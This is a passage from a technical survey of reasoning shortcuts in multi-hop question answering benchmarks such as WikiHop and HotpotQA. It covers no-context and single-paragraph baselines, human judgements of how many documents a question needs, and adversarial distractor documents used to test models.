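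Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of the questions in both datasets don't require multi-hop reasoning. The test doesn't quite support this, because finding a sentence that contains the answer is easier than answering the question. A sentence may name several cities, and the model doesn't have to pick the right one. They acknowledge this problem for HotpotQA but think such cases are a minority.

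In WikiHop, a sentence also counts as correct if it contains the answer, whatever it says about it. In the Hanging Gardens example, the sentence listing the countries around the Arabian Sea would count because it includes India, although it has no bearing on where the gardens are. A model could also favour sentences that mention the type of thing the question asks for, the same cue that helps the no-context baseline. It is therefore unclear how much the 66.1% adds to the 59.7%.

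On the other hand, these models were fairly weak by later standards, and a better one might find more of the sentences. The scores are rough estimates of how often one sentence is enough to locate the answer, and could be too high or too low.

### Multiple choice and span answers

To test whether WikiHop's candidate lists caused its problem, Chen and Durrett made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, which normally has no candidate list. Each question had ten options: the right answer and nine other names picked at random from the documents. They also made a version of WikiHop in which the model had to mark the answer in the text.

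They tested two models that read the documents. BiDAF++ is a stronger descendant of BiDAF. MemNet, a memory network, goes over the documents several times and updates its representation of the question after each pass, so its design should suit multi-hop questions better. On the multiple-choice versions, neither was much better than the no-context baseline:

| Model | HotpotQA, multiple choice | WikiHop, multiple choice |
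|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| MemNet | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| BiDAF++ | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| BiDAF++, trained to mark spans | 76.0% | 59.9% |

The baseline scored 68.0% on HotpotQA, where guessing would score 10%, and BiDAF++ scored only 2.0 points higher when given all the documents. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that random options make the test easy. If a question asks for a city and nine of the ten options are people and films, a model can pick the only city without reading the documents. Adding more random options lowered every model's score, but the baseline's score stayed close to the others.

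BiDAF++ and MemNet differ much more when they must extract a span of text as the answer than when they choose from a list. On ordinary HotpotQA, BiDAF++ gets an F1 of 56.5% and MemNet 26.1%. On the span version of WikiHop, they get 46.1% and 19.2%. These gaps are 27 to 30 points, compared with at most 1.3 points on multiple choice. Given a list of candidate answers, both models could apparently get most of their score by matching names to questions, which hid a large difference in how well they read.

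The training format also matters. The last row of the table shows a BiDAF++ model that was trained to mark answer spans, then tested on multiple choice by selecting the option that matched its best-scoring span. On HotpotQA it beat the version trained on multiple choice by 6 points. A model that never sees answer options during training can't learn to match questions with them, so it has to learn something about the text. There was no such gain on WikiHop, possibly because the training treated the first appearance of the answer as the correct span, and that appearance may be in an irrelevant document.

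Chen and Durrett advise researchers to prefer models trained to select answer spans from the text, and to run a no-context baseline on any multiple-choice dataset. Requiring a span makes it hard to answer without the text, but a model may still need only one passage.

Later models that write out the WikiHop answer also score lower than models that choose from the list of candidates. *Peek Across* (2023) reports exact-match scores of 61.9% to 65.2% on the development set for four models that generate the answer from the question and documents. Large models that choose a candidate get about 79% on the same questions. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, since exact match counts a different correct name for the same place as wrong.

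### Single-paragraph BERT on HotpotQA

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested HotpotQA in its usual span format using BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text before it is trained on a specific task. Their version processes the question with one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, it outputs an answer (a span, "yes" or "no") and a score for the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model can compare scores across paragraphs, but it can't use a fact from one paragraph to interpret another.

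Single-paragraph BERT reached an F1 of 67.08% on the development set. In March 2019, the best model on the public leaderboard had 69.76% on the test set. DFGN, a graph network that connects paragraphs, had 68.49% when combined with BERT. This is the most informative comparison, because both models have the benefit of BERT's earlier training, and connecting the paragraphs seems to add less than two points. (In their survey of shortcuts, Ho and colleagues accidentally swap this model with the sentence-factored one.)

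One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find out that the animal is the bonobo and then look up its former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so a reader can answer without using any information about the reserve.

To test how far such matching goes, Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". The model still scored 52.13% F1 on these fragments, more than three quarters of its original score. Most of the fragments omit the details that should make the question multi-hop, so the model must often be picking an answer because it is the right type.

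Comparison questions were much harder for it. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them into three groups:

| Type of comparison question | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" | 45% | 54.46% |
| May need both, depending on the text | 36% | 56.16% |
| One paragraph is enough | 17% | 70.54% |

Most of these questions have two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. The model's score of 54.46% on the questions that need both paragraphs is therefore close to chance, as expected if it can't connect paragraphs. This shows that HotpotQA contains questions that this shortcut can't solve.

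The model also did much worse when it had to find its own paragraphs in Wikipedia. Its F1 fell to 38.40%, compared with 48.87% for the best multi-hop system. Much of the fall came from the search program, which often missed the necessary paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the model's F1 was 39.12%. Adding the two paragraphs that the question's author had used raised it to 53.12%, even though the model still read each paragraph separately and had some 500 others to choose from.

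The BERT results are harder to interpret than the GRU results because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so it may have already learned some of the facts in the withheld paragraph. Using those facts would still be a shortcut, but one that depends on BERT's pretraining as well as on the dataset.

### Removing documents from masked WikiHop

An older experiment suggests the opposite. Welbl and colleagues used the masked version of the dataset, in which random placeholders replace the candidates' names, and removed every document that doesn't mention a candidate. The removed documents can include the article on the query's subject.

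| Model and dataset | All documents | Only documents that mention a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, WikiHop | 54.5% | 44.6% |
| BiDAF, WikiHop, validated questions | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| BiDAF, MedHop | 33.7% | 30.4% |
| FastQA, WikiHop | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| FastQA, WikiHop, validated questions | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| FastQA, MedHop | 31.3% | 28.6% |

BiDAF's score fell 9.9 points when the texts containing no candidate were removed, which is good evidence that it combines documents on some questions. These texts cannot supply the answer directly, and the placeholders prevent BiDAF from recognising a familiar name. A removed text could therefore help only by changing how the model reads the remaining ones. For instance, the article on the Hanging Gardens could direct it to the sentence "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7". BiDAF's score fell even though removing irrelevant text should also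 make the task easier, which may be why FastQA's WikiHop score rose.

Welbl and colleagues don't describe retraining the models for this test, so part of the fall in scores could come from the unfamiliar make-up of the input. On the validated questions, which annotators had judged to need several documents, BiDAF lost only 2.1 points. If the fall on the full test set came from following chains of documents, it should have been at least as large on these questions. The validated set is smaller, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the result weakens the case that BiDAF follows the intended chains.

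The same experiment also works as a partial-input test. With names hidden, BiDAF kept about four fifths of its accuracy when given only the documents that mention candidates, while random choice gets 12.2%. A good part of its score therefore seems to come from cues within those documents. A no-context baseline couldn't detect these cues because it is given no documents.

### What two scores imply about the overlap

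Entity-GCN answers 64.8% of the questions correctly, and the no-context baseline answers 59.7%. The two models may be right about different questions, so reading could help on more than 5.1% of them, the difference between the two scores.

Let *r* be the reader's accuracy and *n* the no-context model's. Let *g* (gains) be the share of all questions that only the reader gets right, and *l* (losses) the share that only the no-context model gets right. The questions that both get right cancel out in the subtraction, so

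*r* − *n* = *g* − *l*.

Since *l* can't be negative, *g* is at least *r* − *n*. And *g* can't be larger than *r*, or than the share of questions that the no-context model misses. Therefore

max(0, *r* − *n*) ≤ *g* ≤ min(*r*, 1 − *n*).

For Entity-GCN, *g* lies between 5.1% and 40.3%. At the lower end, Entity-GCN correctly answers every question that the no-context model does, plus another 5.1% of the total. At the upper end, it answers every question that the no-context model misses, but fails on many that the no-context model answers from the names alone, amounting to 35.2% of the total. If the two models' successes were independent, *g* would be 64.8% × 40.3%, or 26.1%. The true figure is probably lower because both models receive the same names and were trained on the same questions, so their successes are likely to overlap more than they would by chance.

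The same calculation for other pairs of scores gives:

| Reader | Accuracy | No-context accuracy | Right where the no-context model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coref-GRU, WikiHop | 56.0% | 59.7% | 0% to 40.3% |
| MHQA-GRN, WikiHop | 62.8% | 59.7% | 3.1% to 40.3% |
| Entity-GCN, WikiHop | 64.8% | 59.7% | 5.1% to 40.3% |
| BiDAF++, multiple-choice HotpotQA | 70.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% to 32.0% |
| BiDAF++ trained on spans, multiple-choice HotpotQA | 76.0% | 68.0% | 8.0% to 32.0% |

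These ranges are too wide to support many conclusions. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would replace each range with a single number. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models as judges of what went wrong in an AI agent's work. It uses the same identity and reports losses as well as gains for this reason.

Even an exact value of *g* wouldn't measure multi-hop reasoning. When the no-context model misses a question, a reader may still answer it correctly from a single document or by luck. A reader may also follow the intended chain on a question that the no-context model guesses correctly.

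### The debate about partial-input tests

Researchers have drawn conclusions from both high and low partial-input scores, and both inferences are disputed. Most of this debate concerns natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models that see only the hypothesis do well on several such datasets.

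Feng and colleagues argue that a low score from a model given only part of the input does not prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. They made an artificial dataset in which each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis another. The two code words together determine the label, but neither is informative alone, so a model given only one of the sentences can do no better than chance. A model given both can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

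A milder version of this appears in SNLI, a real dataset. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the questions that had looked hard. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The training data contained similar pairs in which children smile at cameras, so the noun suggested a contradiction.

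The document-cue rule, which picks an answer because a certain document is present, scored 74.6% on WikiHop before filtering. A no-context baseline would not detect this shortcut because it receives no documents.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to inferring that models trained on a dataset ignore part of the input because models can answer it from the rest. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, comes close to making this inference, since it takes above-chance partial-input scores to suggest that models learn to exploit spurious correlations. But a person who learned a task from complete examples might still learn to do it properly, even if the examples contained giveaway cues.

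Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context of 600 examples that a simple model or a partial-input model had answered correctly, so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they replaced a premise set in a green field with one set in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been trained on ordinary full examples and mostly changed its answers. Its accuracy was about 75% on one half of the examples and averaged about 73% on the other.

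The paper's title overstates these results. When the correct label changed from "neutral" to "implied", RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time, although the paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%. The paper concludes more cautiously that a strong partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but not proof that they are.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger test on ten datasets. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example, such as an unrelated premise, and measured how often the model changed its answer as it should. On MNLI, another inference dataset, the rate ranged from 47% to 82% across models. On the reading datasets it was above 95%, even though partial-input models had scored 32 to 71 points above the baseline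 of always giving the most common answer. The partial-input scores were therefore poor predictors of whether models given the full input would ignore part of it.

The high rates on reading questions don't rule out simple word matching. A random passage usually shares few words with the question, so a model that only matches words would also detect the change, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also needs a default answer such as "no answer", which WikiHop doesn't have.

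Adding mismatched pairs to the training data left the accuracy of the model T5-large on MNLI unchanged at 89.3%, but raised the share of mismatched premises to which it responded correctly from 71.5% to 99.7%. Two models can thus have the same benchmark score and differ a lot in how much of the input they use.

Both objections seem right, and they limit what the no-context baseline shows about WikiHop. A model can score around 60% without any documents, so a score at that level is not evidence of multi-hop reasoning. It also isn't evidence that Entity-GCN made no use of the documents.

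### Later WikiHop scores

Scores rose well above this level once transformers, the type of network behind BERT, could read all of a question's documents at once. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) reported 81.9% on the test set in May 2020, when the previous best was 78.3%. *Big Bird* (2020) reported 82.3%, and *RealFormer* (2020) reported 84.4%, which ranked first on the leaderboard in June 2021.

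The RealFormer model's median score on the development set was 79.2%. By the calculation above, at least 19.5% of all questions must be ones that it gets right and the no-context baseline gets wrong. That is a real improvement, but the baseline is a small network trained only on WikiHop's 43,738 training questions. There appears to be no published no-context score for a pretrained model on WikiHop, but such a model would probably score higher than this baseline. Using BERT raised the hypothesis-only score on SNLI from 67.0% to 70.1%, and on WikiHop a pretrained model could also use facts about the subjects learned in pretraining.

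The newer models can still match questions with names. *ETC* (2020) describes the model that RealFormer modifies. That model gives each candidate its own place in the input, links it to the places in the text where the same name appears, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

It's also unclear how much these models gain from connecting distant documents. Beltagy and colleagues compared Longformer with a RoBERTa model that reads the documents in segments of up to 512 word pieces and combines the results only at the end. Each WikiHop question comes with about 14 documents averaging about 100 words, so a segment holds only a few of them. RoBERTa got 72.4% on the development set, and Longformer got 73.8% with the same amount of training and 75.0% with more. Reading everything together thus added 1.4 points when training was equal. RoBERTa may still connect documents within a segment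 or when it combines the results, so its score doesn't show that 72.4% of the questions need only one document.

### Language models given only the options

Recent studies have again tested whether models can pick the right answer from the options alone, this time with language models and mostly on exam questions. In a choices-only test, the model is given the options but not the question, which is less than the no-context baseline is given. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that language models beat random guessing on choices-only versions of two widely used benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, even when "I don't know" is one of the options. Longer reasoning did not significantly increase choices-only accuracy for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

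*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 language models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than when writing a free answer, because they exploited information in the options. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance. This resembles the result for BiDAF++ on HotpotQA, where training without a list of options produced a better reader.

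Lists of answer options can also hide differences between language models, as they did between BiDAF++ and MemNet. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on four medical benchmarks and found that smaller models trailed larger ones by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them. In another test, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the questions from their four options. A language model that picks the right option without seeing the question may therefore have recognised the question from its options, which the small network in the WikiHop baseline could not have done.

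## Human judgements of whether several documents are needed

Partial-input scores measure how often a model can answer questions without some of the text, but someone has to read the questions to find out which features make that possible. People who read questions from WikiHop and HotpotQA found many that need only one document, though their estimates of how many differ widely.

### A reading of 100 WikiHop questions

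Welbl and colleagues checked 100 questions from WikiHop's development set against their documents:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| One answer follows from several documents | 36% |
| One answer is likely, given several documents | 9% |
| Several candidates are plausible | 15% |
| Candidates differ in how general they are | 11% |
| One document is enough | 9% |
| The answer does not follow from the documents | 12% |
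| Wikidata and Wikipedia disagree | 8% |

Only 45% of the sampled questions are clearly the kind that WikiHop was meant to contain. Ambiguous or unsupported answers (46%) are much more common in the sample than questions that need only one document. For example, one question asks which administrative entity West Suffolk belongs to, and the candidates include both Suffolk and England. Both are true, but only one counts as correct. A question about the father of Louis Auguste needs only one document, because a single text mentions both Louis Auguste and the answer, Louis XIV of France.

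An annotator answered 74% of 100 questions correctly, having known 9% of the answers beforehand. Human accuracy was 85% on 100 development questions that had passed a validation step. In their abstract, Welbl and colleagues compare this 85% with a best model score of 54.5%, but BiDAF got that score on the full masked test set. On validated questions, BiDAF scored 59.8% with names masked and 49.7% with names visible.

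Later models passed the human score of 74%. RealFormer's median development score, for example, was 79.2%. This doesn't show that they read better than people. The human score is based on only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A model trained on 43,738 questions can also learn whether WikiHop's answer tends to be the county or the country, which a careful human reader has to guess.

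### The crowd study

Welbl and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge development questions. Three annotators saw each question presented as a statement of fact with the answer filled in, along with only the chain of documents leading to that answer. They said whether they already knew the fact, whether it followed from the texts, was likely or did not follow, and whether one document or several were needed.

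Annotators already knew the fact 4.6% of the time. On 9.5% of the questions, they reached no majority on whether the fact follows. On the rest, the majority chose "follows" for 59.8%, "likely" for 14.2% and "does not follow" for 25.9%. Of the facts judged "follows" or "likely", the majority marked 55.9% as needing several documents and 44.1% as needing only one. Multiplying these shares implies that about 37% of all the sampled questions had a supported answer that needed several documents.

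The 44.1% was higher than Welbl and colleagues had expected, and much higher than the 17% in their own reading, where 9 of the 54 questions with a single supported answer needed only one document. Among the cases marked "single", they found many like the query about Witold Cichy's country of citizenship. The first text describes Cichy as "a Polish footballer" born in Wodzisław, and the second says that Wodzisław is a town in southern Poland. A reader who knows that Polish people come from Poland needs only the first text. WikiHop's filter had removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's own article, but it missed this one because the article says "Polish" rather than "Poland".

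The annotators' judgement seems right. The intended chain is the weaker evidence, because being born in a Polish town doesn't settle a person's citizenship. Whether the second document is needed also depends on the form of the answer. A model that picks from a list can match "Polish" to the candidate Poland, but one that must mark the answer in the text needs a document containing the word "Poland".

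The study's design could have biased the 44.1% in either direction. An annotator who has been told that the answer is Poland will easily see "Polish" as sufficient, which makes "single" more likely. But annotators who see only the chain can't notice shortcuts that depend on the other documents, such as choosing the only candidate of the right type.

### How far the annotators agreed

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators after allowing for chance:

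κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, and *P*ₑ is the share who would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.253 for whether the fact follows and 0.281 for whether one document or several are needed. Welbl and colleagues call this level of agreement "fair", following a common scale.

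Agreement between annotators was quite low. If individual annotators chose "several" about as often as the majority did, the agreement expected by chance (*P*ₑ) is about 0.51, and a kappa of 0.281 means that two annotators agreed about 65% of the time. With three annotators and two options, all three would then have agreed on slightly less than half of the questions, and a two-to-one vote would have decided the rest.

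Kappa can be low even when annotators nearly always agree, if almost all their answers are the same. Two annotators checked 100 questions for *REALHOP* (2026), a benchmark with invented names as answers, and agreed on 95 of them. Because one objected to only four questions and the other to five, their kappa works out at 0.42. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, asked workers whether short written explanations were enough to answer HotpotQA questions. The majority said yes for 95.2% of the explanations, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.263. The low kappa for "one or several" on WikiHop, by contrast, reflects real disagreement, since the votes split almost evenly.

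Part of the problem may be that people are bad at noticing steps they can easily perform. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) had 40 crowd workers answer multi-hop questions, split such questions into parts and combine the partial answers. The workers then labelled seven questions as needing one fact or several. They answered the multi-hop questions with 80.2% accuracy, but their labels were right only 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The instructions gave "Where was the 40th President of the United States born?" as an example of a question that needs several facts. Someone who knows that the 40th President was Ronald Reagan may see only one fact to look up.

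People who know the definition well can agree more closely. Two evaluators of *SagaQA* (2026), a benchmark about television series, reached a kappa of 0.61, but they checked only 25 questions, and one of them was a co-author.

### The validated test set

Welbl and colleagues used the same crowd procedure to choose the validated part of WikiHop's test set. A question qualified if at least two of its three annotators said that the fact follows (an answer of "likely" did not count) and a majority also said that it requires several documents.

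Annotators disagreed so often that this vote must have let in some single-document questions and excluded some multi-hop ones. A question on which annotators are equally likely to say "one" or "several" has an even chance of passing that part of the test. The annotators also never saw the other candidate answers, so the vote could not remove questions like the one about West Suffolk. Such questions may account for some of the 15% that the human reader got wrong on validated data.

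MedHop requires specialist knowledge, so Welbl and colleagues annotated a fifth of its test set themselves. That is only about 109 questions before any selection, so scores on MedHop's validated questions are very imprecise. In a separate sample of 100 development questions, an annotator who read only the relevant abstracts judged that the answer followed or was likely in 68%. Most of the rest were missing a protein interaction needed to connect the two drugs.

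### HotpotQA with one paragraph missing

Mavi and colleagues recommend two ways for dataset builders to check with people whether a question is multi-hop. They can ask annotators whether the question needs several texts, as the WikiHop study did. They can also give annotators a single text and see whether they can answer the question.

Min and colleagues tested people on 200 of HotpotQA's bridge questions. Graduate students in natural language processing saw the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other paragraph that the question's author had used. A different group saw all ten paragraphs. F1 was 87.37% with all ten and 82.06% with nine, so withholding a supposedly necessary paragraph lowered F1 by only about five points.

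To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They excluded four because the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
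| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Single-hop | 8% | When was Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" released? |

The Hefferline question needs both paragraphs because the distractors mention other universities. In the *Kiss and Tell* question, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so the description of him as a shipbuilder is unnecessary whatever the distractors contain. A single sentence answers the question about the album.

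Better distractors could therefore fix at most the 35% of questions in the second row. The 34% in the last two rows would still need only one paragraph.

The 27% and the five-point drop are somewhat hard to reconcile. If people could only guess between two or three plausible answers on the multi-hop questions, F1 should have fallen by roughly 10 to 15 points. Some students may have known the missing fact or inferred it from other clues. The groups may also have differed in ability, and with 200 questions chance could account for a few points.

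### Why estimates for HotpotQA differ

Yang and colleagues got a very different result when they read 100 development and test questions. They judged 92% multi-hop, 6% answerable from one of the two paragraphs, and 2% unanswerable. Their sample included comparison questions, which more often need both paragraphs. They also seem to have considered only the two paragraphs behind each question, so they would not have noticed weak distractors.

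Neither difference explains the whole gap, since a third of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues read need only one paragraph, regardless of the distractors. The remaining disagreement is probably about what counts as a step. Yang and colleagues counted the question about the baseball player nicknamed "The Cobra" as multi-hop, although a reader can answer it without checking his team, just as a reader can answer the Kaiser question without checking the shipbuilding.

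People also disagree about which sentences matter. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer 1,000 questions and mark the supporting facts, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The original answers had an F1 of 91.40%, but the answer and the supporting facts both matched exactly on only 52.30% of the questions. Inoue and colleagues point out that even a correctly marked sentence can contain facts that the reasoning doesn't use.

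Language models acting as judges reach a result close to that of Yang and colleagues. In *HopWeaver*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had five models assess samples of HotpotQA questions, and the models judged 92.8% of the bridge questions to be truly multi-hop. The stated criterion was that no single document may be enough to derive the answer. The redundant and single-hop questions should have failed this criterion, so the wording of the questions probably influenced the judges.

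Shen and colleagues compared their judges' ranking with the choices of three students, and it matched the majority in 94% of 50 question pairs. But the students chose the better question in each pair, which doesn't test whether the judges can recognise a multi-hop question. The judges were also selected mainly for giving consistent scores, which doesn't rule out consistent mistakes.

### Needed by whom, and among which documents

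Much of this disagreement comes from treating the number of hops as a property of the question alone. Let *K* be what a reader already knows and *C* the set of supplied documents. A document *d* is needed for the answer *a* if

*K* and *C* together imply *a*, but *K* and *C* without *d* do not.

Both *K* and *C* can change the result. One WikiHop query asks who publishes *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. The first document names the IEEE Information Theory Society, and the second gives the full name of the IEEE. An engineer doesn't need the second document, but someone who has never seen the abbreviation does. The WikiHop study asked annotators whether they already knew the fact, but that doesn't detect background knowledge such as the meaning of an abbreviation. A language model that learned many such facts in training may need fewer documents than either reader.

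The weak-distractor questions show the effect of *C*. A reader who argues that "only one actress here held a government position, so she must be the one" relies on knowing that the answer is in the supplied texts. If a paragraph about another actress with a government position were added, this argument would fail and the reader would need the paragraph about the film, even though the question would be the same.

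Even a reliable human judgement only describes how a person could answer a question, and a model may answer it differently. In *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference*, Dhingra, Jin and colleagues (2018) compared an ordinary reading model with Coref-GRU, which links mentions of the same thing. They used WikiHop questions whose answers annotators had judged to follow from the texts.

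| Model and number of training questions | Judged to need one document | Judged to need several |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader, 1,000 | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary reader, 5,000 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Ordinary reader, all | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Coref-GRU, 1,000 | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Coref-GRU, 5,000 | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| Coref-GRU, all | 61.6% | 61.4% |

With the full training set, questions that people judged to need several documents were barely harder than the others for either model. The ordinary reader did clearly worse on these questions only when it was trained on 1,000 questions. The models trained on the full set may have learned to combine documents, but they could also have answered both groups by matching names to questions, as the no-context baseline does. The noisy labels would also hide part of any real difference.

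## Tests that add misleading documents

Weak distractors make many of HotpotQA's shortcuts possible, so one test is to add stronger ones. Suppose a question asks which city a company has its headquarters in, and only one paragraph mentions a headquarters. A researcher can add a paragraph about another company with its headquarters elsewhere. The right answer stays the same, but the shortcut now leads to two cities. A model that follows the intended steps should keep its answer, while one that relied on the shortcut should often switch.

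A partial-input test shows what a specially trained model can do without some of the text. Adding misleading documents keeps all the necessary evidence and tests an ordinary model, so it reveals more about how that model gets its answers.

### Jiang and Bansal's false documents

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, made false documents for HotpotQA by altering copies of the paragraph that contains the answer. One of their examples concerns the singer Sachin Warrier, who once worked as a software engineer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. One paragraph names the employer as Tata Consultancy Services. Another puts the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for that word. The procedure has three steps:

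1. Change the answer. A program copies the Tata paragraph and replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", which it finds among the ten nearest words according to GloVe's word vectors. If no neighbour is suitable, it borrows an answer from another question.
2. Replace the bridge entity. The copy now puts Tata's headquarters in Delhi, which contradicts the real paragraph. The program therefore replaces the company's name with a random article title, "Valencia Street Circuit". It also replaces the other paragraph's title wherever that appears, so nothing connects Warrier to Delhi.
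3. Balance the titles. A random title would normally appear in no other supplied document, so a model could learn to ignore paragraphs with isolated titles. The program therefore adds a real paragraph that contains the same title.

Each added document replaces a distractor. With the false document present, the model changed its answer from Mumbai to Delhi.

Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they read. They also checked 50 altered questions and found none in which a false document contradicted the right answer. But the procedure doesn't work on some questions. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph names the film, identifies it as her debut and lists its producers. No false document can make the other paragraph necessary without contradicting this one.

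In the main test, the program added four false documents for each supporting paragraph that contained the answer. The exact match score of the baseline, a descendant of BiDAF that Yang and colleagues had released with HotpotQA, fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. The program left comparison questions, about 21% of the total, unchanged, so the whole loss came from the other questions, where the score fell by about 20 points on average. When the baseline got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its new answer overlapped a false document 96.3% of the time.

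Jiang and Bansal also tried two ways of encouraging multi-hop reasoning. The first trains the model to mark the supporting facts as well as the answer. The second uses a two-hop model that processes the text twice, each time weighting the question's words by importance. This model is also trained to mark the bridge entity, here Tata Consultancy Services, after the first pass.

| Model | Ordinary training, original test | Ordinary training, altered test | Training with false documents, original test | Training with false documents, altered test |
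|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 42.32% | 26.67% | 41.55% | 37.65% |
| One-hop, marks supporting facts | 43.12% | 34.00% | 45.12% | 44.65% |
| Two-hop | 47.68% | 34.71% | 45.71% | 40.72% |
| Two-hop, marks supporting facts | 46.41% | 32.30% | 47.08% | 46.87% |

With ordinary training, each change raised the score on the altered test by seven or eight points, but combining them gave a lower score than either alone. Much of the two-hop design's advantage also comes from training in which the bridge entity is identified. Without this signal, the model's score fell by 4.4 points on the original test and 2.9 on the altered one. Removing the component that weights the question's words lowered the scores by only 1.6 and 2.3 points. Teaching a model which evidence to find seems to have mattered at least as much as giving it a second pass.

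Jiang and Bansal recommend that the last step of a question in future datasets contain few specific words, so that a model has little to match. A good example, they say, is the question about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer. Min and colleagues classify the same question as one with weak distractors. They can both be right, because a vague last step makes word matching harder but doesn't stop a model from picking the only answer of the right type.

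### Distractors chosen to fool a model

Min and colleagues used real paragraphs instead of false ones. For each question, they retrieved the 50 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia that best matched its words. They then scored all 50 with single-paragraph BERT, which reads each paragraph separately, and used the eight rated most likely to contain the answer as the new distractors. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors.

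The model's F1 fell from 67.08% to 46.84%. When the 50 paragraphs were limited to the same type of subject, such as a person, as the paragraphs needed to answer the question, F1 fell to 40.73%. Some of this fall is due to the method, since the model being tested was used to pick the paragraphs most likely to fool it. Jiang and Bansal's documents don't have this problem because their program generates them without using any model.

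### What models learn from retraining

Models recover much of their accuracy when researchers also add misleading documents to the training data. Jiang and Bansal's baseline rose from 26.67% to 37.65% on the altered test. It might have learned either to connect documents or to recognise the false ones. The Delhi document describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an information technology company headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra", although Delhi isn't in Maharashtra. A model could learn to avoid text like this without finding out where Warrier worked.

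Jiang and Bansal ruled out one such cue. Models trained without the title-balancing step did equally well on a test that included it, so they had apparently not learned to ignore isolated titles. When the number of false documents doubled to eight, the retrained baseline's score fell from 37.65% to 34.14%. The baseline kept most of its gain from retraining, but the extra documents came from the same program as the first four and probably had the same oddities.

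Min and colleagues' results show that a model can recover without learning multi-hop reasoning. After retraining on the new kind of distractor, single-paragraph BERT reached 60.10% F1 on the altered test, although it still had no way to connect paragraphs. Retraining also lowered its F1 on the original distractors from 67.08% to 59.12%, so it had adapted to the new distractors at the expense of the original ones.

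Retraining can even teach a model to use the misleading text as a clue. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) inserted false sentences into HotpotQA's paragraphs. Their program turned the question into a statement, changed the words describing one hop and added a wrong answer. For a question about the island 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital, it produced a sentence about an "island of Guangzhou" to the southwest. The model changed its answer from Laysan, which was correct, to Guangzhou.

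Ding and colleagues then trained the HotpotQA baseline only on altered questions. It got 49.0% exact match on altered questions, which include the false sentences, but only 41.0% on the originals. One likely reason is that the program's false sentences follow a pattern in comparison questions. If the question offers two names, the false sentence always supports the wrong one. If the answer is yes or no, the false sentence is affirmative for "yes" and negative for "no". A model that has learned this pattern can work out the answer from the false sentence in 18.4% of the questions.

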